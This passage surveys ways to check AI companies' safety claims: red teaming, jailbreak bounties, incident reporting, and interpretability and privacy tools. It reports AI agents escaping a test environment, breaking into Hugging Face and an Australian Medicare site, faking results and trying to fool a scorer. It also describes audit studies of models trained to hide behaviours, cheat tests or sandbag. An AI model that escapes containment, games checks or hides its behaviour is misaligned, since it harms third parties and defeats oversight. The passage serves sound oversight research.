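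Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for both problems in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported that a factory was within the legal limit when it wasn't. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

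AI would be a harder case than pollution because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a company's safety argument is convincing, while anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution measurement. Few organizations could audit a leading AI company, so assigning them at random wouldn't offer much variety. A common fund would be easier to arrange. The six companies that signed the accord could pay into one and let somebody else choose the auditors, but its terms have each company choose its own.

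## Red teams, bounties and incident reports

An auditor mostly checks claims that a company has already made. Brundage and colleagues also wanted people to look for failures that nobody at the company had thought of, either by attacking its systems on its behalf or by reporting faults for a reward. When a system did fail, they wanted its developer to tell others.

### Thinking like an attacker

The people who build an AI system expect others to use it in certain ways, so they tend to be bad at guessing how it will fail or how a criminal might abuse it. A red team tries to make up for this by thinking and acting like an attacker to find flaws in a plan, an organization or a technical system. Red teams were routine in computer security by 2020, but few AI developers had the necessary skills, and Brundage and colleagues thought the existing methods weren't good enough for AI.

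An exercise on a new language model usually goes something like this:

1. The company decides which harms worry it most, such as help with cyberattacks.
2. It recruits people who know those subjects and gives them an early version of the model, sometimes without all of its safeguards.
3. The testers try to get the model to do harm, and record what they tried and how it responded.
4. The company's staff judge how serious each result is and change the model or its safeguards.
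5. They turn the successful attacks into automatic tests for later versions.

A successful attack is strong evidence against a company's safety claim. If a company says its model won't help anyone write malicious software and a tester gets that help in an afternoon, the claim was wrong. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because it shows only that these testers didn't find a way in the time they had. Brundage and colleagues wrote that having a red team could make a company's safety claims more believable, provided that effective methods exist and the company demonstrably uses them.

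"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended that companies keep their own red teams if they could afford to. It also proposed a professional red-teaming community with members from many organizations, which would concentrate on one kind of AI, such as language models. Small companies that couldn't afford a good red team could share one. Members could publish good practices, study past cases together and warn the whole industry about weaknesses they kept finding. Computer security already pooled similar knowledge in MITRE's ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques real attackers use.

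Trade secrets are one obstacle. Self-driving car companies could learn a lot from each other's failures, but fierce competition gives them good reason to keep outsiders away from their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggested such companies could at least share whatever wasn't secret.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" also describes the risk that a close community of testers might end up using the same methods everywhere. Suppose each of 30 testers has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw in a model. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 79%. If they have all learned the same techniques, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and in the extreme case the chance is still only 5%. A report that 30 experts found nothing would not show which case applied. Companies now also use AI agents as attackers, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in October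 2026, and copies of one model are especially likely to miss the same flaws.

### Red teaming at OpenAI and in public

OpenAI began using outside red teams in 2022, when it invited experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2 before a wider release. For GPT-4 it recruited more than 50 people from fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk. It acknowledged in the system card, a safety document published with the model in March 2023, that these testers came disproportionately from English-speaking Western countries. For GPT-4o, a year later, it used more than 100 testers who together spoke 45 languages.

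In September 2023 OpenAI set up a standing network of outside testers. The network has some of the advantages of the community that Brundage and colleagues wanted, but OpenAI chooses the testers and what they work on. The testers also can't easily tell a rival company about a weakness it probably shares.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models before release, to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for instance through bounties, and to share information about risks. Most of the leading American developers had thus agreed to versions of three mechanisms from the 2020 report within about three years. But the commitments didn't specify how long a red-teaming exercise should last or what a company had to publish about it. In 2025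 Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 signatories on their public conduct. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half.

The White House also supported a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. More than 2,200 people took turns attacking eight language models in sessions of less than an hour. They held over 17,000 conversations, and about 15% of these produced a failure that the judges accepted. Many participants weren't specialists, so the results give some indication of how easy it was to find faults in the models of the time. They are weak evidence of which company's model was safest, because participants chose their own targets and tasks.

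In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared red teaming exercises and found that they differed in their aims, in what the testers could see, and in what the company did with the results. They warned that without a common standard, a company could hold a token exercise and get credit for a thorough one.

Even a careful test can mislead. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several universities and AI companies re-examined 12 published defenses for language models. Most of the defenses had stopped nearly every attack in their inventors' own tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests were honest, but they used attacks that took no account of the defense, and a real attacker will usually change tactics after the first failure.

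Red teams, like auditors, should report how much time they had, what they could see, and whether they could adapt their attacks to the safeguards.

### Paying strangers to find faults

A red team works for the company or at its invitation. In 2020, an outsider who noticed a problem in an AI system usually had no formal way to report it and no reward for doing so. Brundage and colleagues cited an algorithm that affected the health care of millions of patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered racial bias in it, but only after a lot of work. People without the skills for that kind of analysis had complained on social media or gone to the press.

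Software companies used bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who find security flaws and report them privately. A bounty gives hackers a legal alternative to selling or publishing a flaw. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI developers offer bounties for reports of bias and unsafe behavior. They hoped more people would then examine AI systems, making developers' claims about them easier to support or refute.

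Copying the idea raises several design problems:

- **Pay.** Security experts broadly agree that a flaw exposing every customer's password is worse than one that crashes a web page. There is no such agreement about whether it is worse for a chatbot to insult one group or to give another worse medical advice.
- **Judging.** The same request to a language model can produce a harmful answer once and a harmless one the next time, so the company has to decide how often a failure must happen before it counts.
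- **Disclosure.** Hackers commonly give a software company a limited time to fix a flaw before they go public. AI had no comparable norm, and if a company can sit on reports indefinitely, its bounty gives outsiders little assurance.
- **Repair.** A company can often fix a bug within days, but it may have no fix for a bias in a trained model. Brundage and colleagues thought it could be worth paying for the report anyway, because users would benefit from knowing about the problem.
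- **Perverse incentives.** A vague bounty can waste the time of skilled people. If it pays for each example, it also rewards those who submit the same failure a hundred times in slightly different words.

Even a well-designed bounty can't show that a system is safe. Some faults are too hard to find from outside, and Brundage and colleagues worried that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance.

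### Twitter's bounty for bias

Twitter ran a bounty of this kind in the summer of 2021. Its software automatically cropped photographs for previews, and users had complained that it favored white faces. Twitter's own study had found small biases toward white people and women, and the company was already abandoning the tool. It then published the code and invited anyone to look for other harms, offering prizes of $500 to $3,500 and giving entrants about a week.

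Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won first prize. He used software to gradually alter pictures of faces and found that the cropping program favored faces that were slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more stereotypically feminine. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favored Latin script over Arabic.

Twitter paid about $7,000 in prizes and got several findings that its own study had missed. But the conditions were unusually good. The tool did one simple thing, anyone could run it at home, and Twitter had little to lose because it was giving the tool up. A company would risk much more by inviting the same scrutiny of its main product. The contest also never became the regular program that Brundage and colleagues had in mind, because Twitter dismissed the team behind it in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.

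The Algorithmic Justice League, an organization that campaigns against harmful uses of AI, published a study in 2022 of bounties for reporting algorithmic harms. The League thought these bounties could help, but that companies couldn't simply copy them from computer security. The people an algorithm harms usually aren't hackers, and they may not agree with the company about what counts as harm. The League therefore recommended that affected communities help design the programs and that people who report problems get better legal protection.

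### Bounties for dangerous answers

In April 2023, OpenAI opened a bug bounty that paid up to $20,000 for a flaw in its website. The bounty excluded the content of its models' answers, so a report that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice did not qualify for a reward.

AI companies have since paid mostly for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any forbidden question. Anthropic published the results of its efforts. It first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype protected by new filters to answer ten forbidden questions. According to the company, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying and nobody succeeded. In February 2025 it opened a revised version to the public for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000.

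The second group attacked a different version, which refused fewer harmless questions, so the comparison isn't perfect. It still shows that an unclaimed bounty, even after 3,000 hours of failed attempts, is weak evidence that such filters are close to unbreakable.

Anthropic raised its top bounty to $25,000 in May 2025, just before it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. That summer, OpenAI offered the same amount for the first universal jailbreak that could get ChatGPT agent, and later GPT-5, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI selected the participants and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. There are good reasons to keep a working method for getting weapons advice secret, but the agreements also mean that the public learns only what OpenAI chooses to release about the results. The bounty therefore helps OpenAI improve its safeguards more than it helps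 outsiders judge them.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a public safety bounty, partly for attacks that trick its AI agents into leaking data or doing something harmful. Ordinary jailbreaks were out of scope, and an attack on an agent had to work at least half the time. This threshold makes judging easier, but it excludes less reliable attacks that can still be a serious problem. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

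These bounties cover a narrow part of the "bias and safety bounties" that Brundage and colleagues proposed. They pay well for findings about rare, catastrophic misuse but have largely left out bias. A company can test for universal jailbreaks with a fixed list of questions, but to pay for reports of bias it would have to decide publicly what it considers unfair.

### Permission to look

Many researchers want a promise that they won't get into trouble more than they want a reward. AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. The company could close the researcher's account or even sue. A bounty protects people who stay within its rules, but not those studying a kind of harm the company left out.

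In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. One objection is that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance, so that the company wouldn't be the only judge of who deserves protection.

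American law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting hackers for good-faith security research, but its application to research on bias is less clear. The policy also doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. A promise from the companies not to penalize such research would therefore help a good deal, and would cost them much less than a bounty.

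### Why companies keep failures to themselves

Brundage and colleagues defined an AI incident as a case in which an AI system behaves in an undesired or unexpected way that causes or could cause harm. When a company reports an incident, other developers can learn from it and customers and regulators can ask better questions, but the company gets the bad publicity.

Suppose ten companies each have one embarrassing incident a year, and reporting it loses a company 10 points but gains each of the others 3 (the numbers are invented). If they all report, each loses 10 points and gains 27. But each would do better still by reading the others' reports and not reporting its own incident. If every company reasons this way, none will report, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma described in the 2019 paper.

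Brundage and colleagues wanted to make it less risky for companies to report incidents. They proposed that a neutral third party collect information from each company under a non-disclosure agreement and remove anything that identified the company. The same organization or another would keep the information in a secure database, which researchers would search for patterns. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots report their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons.

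In the example, anonymity might reduce what a company loses by reporting from 10 points to 2. A company that stays silent still loses nothing, so a selfish company still won't report. A rule that only contributors can read the database would help more. Anonymity is also harder to achieve in AI than in aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. So few companies have the most advanced models that a detailed report would often reveal which company wrote it. If an AI system has broken into somebody's computers, the victim also needs to know whose system it was.

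The Partnership on AI had started the AI Incident Database by 2020. Volunteers and contractors collected cases that were already public, and a separate nonprofit now runs the database. It held more than 1,000 incidents by 2025. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 for 2024 alone, 56% more than the year before. The database is useful for finding examples, but its growth is hard to interpret because people use AI more and journalists write about it more.

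It also misses most of what happens inside companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report* on four leading developers. In these incidents, AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, for example by faking results or escaping from test environments. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

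### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is a good test of voluntary reporting because it was serious, several organizations investigated it, and the victim could publish its own account. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran the models as agents, without their usual safeguards, in an environment it believed it had cut off from the internet. The agents found ways to exchange messages through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and then used it to get out of the environment.

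Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have gained administrator-level control of Artifactory, and reports the flaw to its maker, JFrog |
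| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

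On 6 July, a day after it discovered how badly the agents had compromised Artifactory, OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog. Security engineers have well-established customs for reporting such flaws, but there were none for reporting the agents' behavior. OpenAI acknowledged that its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board. The warning signs had not reached the right people inside the company or anyone outside it, and OpenAI later wrote that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

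Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by "an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that its own agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Both companies had also found the same outside account. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

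Hugging Face's openness probably sped this up. OpenAI learned from the announcement that there was an attack to look for, and the two companies could compare evidence that neither had shared before.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's technical report covers more than two months and includes the company's plans to prevent another incident. METR and Redwood's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), goes deeper but concentrates on the week from 7 to 13 July. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

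Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents seemed to care more about how the test's automatic scorer worked than about finding answers in Hugging Face's data, which Fortune (2026) had reported in July as their aim. Many had ExploitGym exercises that were unintentionally impossible to solve, and they had already worked out how to produce the "flags" that count as answers. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. Securing the answers would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

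Outsiders could check some parts of the story much better than others:

| What OpenAI or the investigators reported | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own timeline |
| They used unknown flaws in Artifactory | JFrog's release notes, which list eight flaws credited to OpenAI |
| About 700 agents took part | None that the public can see, because METR and Redwood examined records from OpenAI |
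| Agents had used message boards since May | What OpenAI's researchers told METR |
| OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate | None from METR and Redwood, because these questions were outside their agreement |

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed readers to the timeline and the release notes within hours of the timeline's publication. These documents are the strongest parts of the record because they come from companies with their own reasons to get the facts right.

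Wijk and colleagues tested OpenAI's data as far as they could by taking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. But at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 agent records contained faked results, which the agents had produced while practicing how to deceive the scorer. All the fakes they found were small experiments, though they couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones. Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI systems that helped them read the records were also "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

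OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It could remove any information that wasn't already public. For commercial reasons, it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out.

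Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and they admitted in a footnote that this influenced some of their wording and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on companies for access can't entirely escape this pressure.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

Early on 19 June, before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The agent did get aggregate statistics and the names of internal files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

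Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI discovered it only when reviewing billions of agent runs after the July incident, and had recorded the case internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after discovering it. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

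It emailed the news at 2:42 in the morning to an address where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening, but the prime minister's office heard nothing until 19 September. So the Australian government was responsible for some of the delay too.

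The public found out on 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. He objected to the delay in notification and the way it was made. The documents show that officials had also wanted to control the timing. After OpenAI disclosed six other incidents in mid-September, the affected agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything about Medicare "without mutual agreement".

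The harm was small, and Australian ministers called the information not particularly sensitive. In the July incident, OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the evidence, but by then Hugging Face had gone public and the FBI was looking for a culprit. Only OpenAI knew about the Medicare case, and it took at least four weeks to disclose it. The theory of incident sharing would predict this difference, but two cases can't prove that publicity caused it. In the Medicare case, it may simply have been harder to work out what one agent had done among billions of runs.

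OpenAI has since promised to disclose incidents faster. In September it introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehavior by its models (KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, 2026). Under the framework, OpenAI should publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. If it had applied the longer limit from 12 August, Australians would have known by the end of that month. But OpenAI decides which category an incident belongs in, and outsiders can't tell when it leaves an incident out.

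### Reporting by law

Brundage and colleagues expected that experience with voluntary reports might eventually help governments require them. California and the European Union now require such reports, but their rules are poorly suited to these two cases.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. They must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports stay confidential, but the office will publish anonymized summaries from 2027, a role close to that of the neutral third party Brundage and colleagues proposed. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls,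 if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under that category, though this is debatable, and the Medicare breach almost certainly would not.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but only once a model is on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI never released. This is a large gap in the reporting duty, because companies test their newest and least understood models internally.

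Some people want much stronger rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked an agent to do and what the agent did. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure the July attack was unprecedented, because "reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary".

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, a company that never searches its records will never miss it. OpenAI learned about the Medicare breach because it went looking, and then faced an inquiry into whether it had committed a crime. Another company might conclude that it is safer not to look. Aviation regulators address this problem by generally waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An AI law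 could similarly reduce penalties for companies that search their records and report quickly, and reserve its heaviest fines for those that hide what they find or keep no records.

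## Interpretability, private computation and secure hardware

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could publish only what OpenAI allowed, partly for commercial reasons. Other checks on AI companies face the same problem, because the evidence is often mixed with customers' data and trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues hoped that technology could help developers prove a claim without disclosing all of this information. Interpretability tools are used to examine a model's internals for the causes of its behavior. Privacy techniques let people compute with data they can't see, and secure hardware can prove to someone far away which program a computer is running.

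### When to believe an explanation

A neural network reaches its answers through a huge number of small calculations, and people can't read its reasons directly from them. If a network labels a photograph as a wolf, an interpretability tool might mark the parts of the picture that mattered most and show that the network relied on the snow in the background. An auditor could then predict that it will make mistakes with other snowy pictures, and check.

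Brundage and colleagues set two tests for an explanation of a model's predictions. It should give the reader enough insight into how the model makes them, and it should be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what happens inside the model. An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If a bank's software turns down a customer because of her postcode, telling her that her income was too low is easy to understand but false. A list of every calculation the software made would be faithful but would give her no useful insight into the decision.

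Researchers had mostly measured the usefulness of explanations by surveying people. An explanation's faithfulness to the model was harder to measure because there was no correct answer to check it against, and anyone who could already predict everything the model would do wouldn't need the explanation.

This makes it hard to catch misleading explanations, which Brundage and colleagues warned could create "unjustified trust". They thought some systems don't need an explanation, for instance if they have a long record of working well. But in sensitive fields they expected interpretability to become a key part of audits, and some uses of AI to depend on it.

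### Looking for hidden behavior

One way to test auditing methods against a known answer is to train a model to have a hidden behavior and see who can find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the versions learned their behavior from sample conversations, and half from invented documents that described it. All of them then had further training, in a weaker or stronger form, not to confess.

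An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its secret. It succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window and 58.0% of the time with its best tool, which didn't look inside the model. With this tool, a second AI system wrote many different openings for a piece of text, the model continued them, and the investigator read the results.

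The interpretability tools did less well. On the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did three or four percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model then often reported faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

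The investigator also overlooked good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, found a feature about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

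These results may depend as much on the investigator as on the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues published their results, and a better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. In an earlier experiment that they describe, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In another, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose. Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, so real audits could succeed less often.

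### Testing whether an explanation predicts anything

Faithfulness is easier to test when an explanation makes a prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for odd behavior in language models' responses to real users' prompts and edit the prompts to find the cause. One model, Gemma, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two numbers "max" and "min", although the first wasn't a maximum. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had evidently caused it.

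Karvonen and colleagues then showed another AI system a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the model's behavior. The system made these predictions with and without each of three interpretability tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, even when the researchers used models from other companies as the predictor. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, which makes the negative result more believable.

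The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. One of them, a natural-language autoencoder, describes a model's internal activity in English. It explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

This is a serious weakness for auditors, who need to know what will make a model misbehave. But Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictor only to read the model's internal activity, because a predictor that could change the prompt could have run the experiment itself. Real auditors are often allowed to use the model, and they may do better to edit the prompt and watch what happens, since the AI investigator's experiments cost only about $1 to $2 per case.

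### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic has made interpretability a regular part of its safety assessments. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it described experiments with several interpretability tools. It also used natural-language autoencoders in that assessment. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the method.

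The method uses two modified copies of the model. The first turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a few paragraphs of English. The second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from those paragraphs alone, and both improve with training. If the description leaves out most of what matters, the reconstruction will be poor. In the finished versions, the reconstruction captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the original activity.

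The tool helped solve a problem with early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

The descriptions can also contain false statements. Given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, so they looked for recurring themes and confirmed them by other methods. The fluent English makes it easy to forget that the descriptions can be wrong, and an outsider who read them without those checks could develop the unjustified trust that Brundage and colleagues feared.

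The tool may be most useful for detecting whether a model recognizes that it's being tested. As discussed earlier, assumptions about this could undermine the safety case for a software agent. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, signs of such recognition appeared in 26% of the problems in one programming test, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't confirm that the signs were correct, because nobody can directly observe what a model believes. But when the researchers made a test more realistic, the signs became less common, as one would expect if the tool works.

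Later system cards also rely on this kind of evidence. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive, which its answers alone could hardly have shown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, includes a section on the model's internals in the part about how reliable the assessment is. Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, and it is a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere in the model.

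Interpretability can suggest where an auditor should look, and sometimes reveal why a model went wrong, but it can't yet show that a model has no hidden faults. Outsiders without white-box access also have to trust Anthropic's account of Claude's internals. Anyone can test the method itself, though, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained autoencoders for open models.

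### Using data without seeing it

Training data can include medical records, private messages and other sensitive information. A thief or a careless employee might get hold of the data, and users may be able to extract parts of it from the finished model. The model itself may also be valuable enough to steal. Brundage and colleagues discussed three techniques that each address part of the problem:

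| Technique | How it works | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to the model | The raw data, which stays with its owner | Private details that the model memorizes, and the model itself |
| Differential privacy | Software adds a controlled amount of random noise | Whether any particular person's record is in the data | Facts about whole groups, and the model itself |
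| Encrypted computation | A computer works on encrypted data without decrypting it | The data and the model, from whoever runs the computer | Whatever the final answer reveals |

The techniques work better together. Hospitals training a shared model could use federated learning to keep patient records on each hospital's own computers, and differential privacy to stop the model from memorizing any one patient's data.

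Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of being in a study, but not from what the study discovers about groups they belong to. If a study finds that smokers are more likely to get cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not she took part. Brundage and colleagues noted that non-experts may have a different idea of privacy in mind when a company tells them their data is private.

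### The coin-flip survey

Brundage and colleagues used a coin-flip survey to explain in a footnote how noise can protect people. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of an AI company's 1,000 employees have seen a colleague skip a required safety test. Employees may be afraid to say yes, so each flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer honestly. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails.

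Imagine that 200 of the employees have seen a skipped test. About 500 people will answer honestly, and 100 of them will say yes. The other 500 will answer at random, and 250 of them will say yes. The researcher sees about 350 yeses, subtracts the 250 that came from chance, and doubles the remaining 100 to get 200. As a formula,

true rate = 2 × (share who say yes) − 1/2

which gives 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%.

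A single answer is weak evidence about the employee who gave it. Of the 350 people who say yes, only about 150 have seen a skipped test. That group includes the 100 who answered honestly and another 50 who said yes because their second coin landed heads. A manager who learns that an employee said yes should raise the probability that the employee has seen a skipped test from 20% to about 43%, so the employee can still plausibly attribute the answer to the coin.

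The noise makes the estimate less exact. With 1,000 employees, it usually falls within about five percentage points of the truth. With 100,000, it usually falls within about half a point, because the random answers cancel out more completely in a large group.

Repeating the survey weakens the privacy protection. If the manager can see ten answers from the same person, who flips new coins for each one, and eight are yes, the probability that this person has seen a skipped test is more than 99%. Systems that use differential privacy therefore need a "privacy budget", a limit on how much all their answers together can reveal about one person.

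In the survey, an employee who has seen a skipped test says yes 75% of the time, and one who hasn't says yes 25% of the time, a ratio of three to one. If people answered honestly 98% of the time and used a coin only for the rest, the ratio would be 99 to one. The company could still truthfully claim to use differential privacy, but a yes would be strong evidence that the employee had seen a skipped test. To verify a claim about privacy, outsiders therefore need to know the ratio and how often the company collects answers.

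### Adding up secrets

Encrypted computation can let rivals answer a question together without showing each other their data. For example, three AI companies could find their total number of serious incidents without any of them revealing its own number.

A company with seven incidents could split the number into three random parts, such as 50, −20 and −23. It keeps one part and gives each of the others one. The other companies do the same. Each then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total number of incidents, but no company has seen enough parts to work out another's number from them. (Two companies could still compare notes and subtract their own numbers from the total.)

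A company could also enter a false number. Encryption keeps the number private but doesn't verify it, so the companies would still need something like an audit to check the inputs.

Encrypted computation could also protect a model that a company shares with auditors, but the extra computing work is a serious obstacle.

A related technique produces a mathematical proof that a model gave a particular answer, without revealing the model. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues considered it orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which uses secure hardware.

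### What an enclave can prove

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents stay protected even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. iPhones, for example, use one to store the data that lets them recognize their owner's face. An enclave in a data center could hold a company's model or an auditor's test questions, and the computer's operator couldn't read either.

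Someone in another building needs evidence that the enclave is real. Remote attestation provides it:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a short code from the software it has loaded. If anyone changes the software, the code changes too.
2. The chip signs the code with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract from it.
3. The enclave sends the signed code to the outsider, along with a new encryption key for messages that only the enclave can read.
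4. The outsider uses the chipmaker's public key to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the code with that of a version they trust.
5. If both checks succeed, the outsider encrypts their data and sends it to the enclave.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip started a particular program, but not that the program does what its owner claims. A program that secretly emails the data to a competitor can pass attestation, so someone also has to inspect the code.

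Google's Project Oak, which Brundage and colleagues discussed at length, combined open-source code with attestation. Its designers wanted to attach to each piece of data a policy on how people may use it. An enclave would pass the data only to another enclave that had proved it would obey the policy. The protection would still depend on how good the policy was, and hardware cannot check a rule such as "don't use this commercially".

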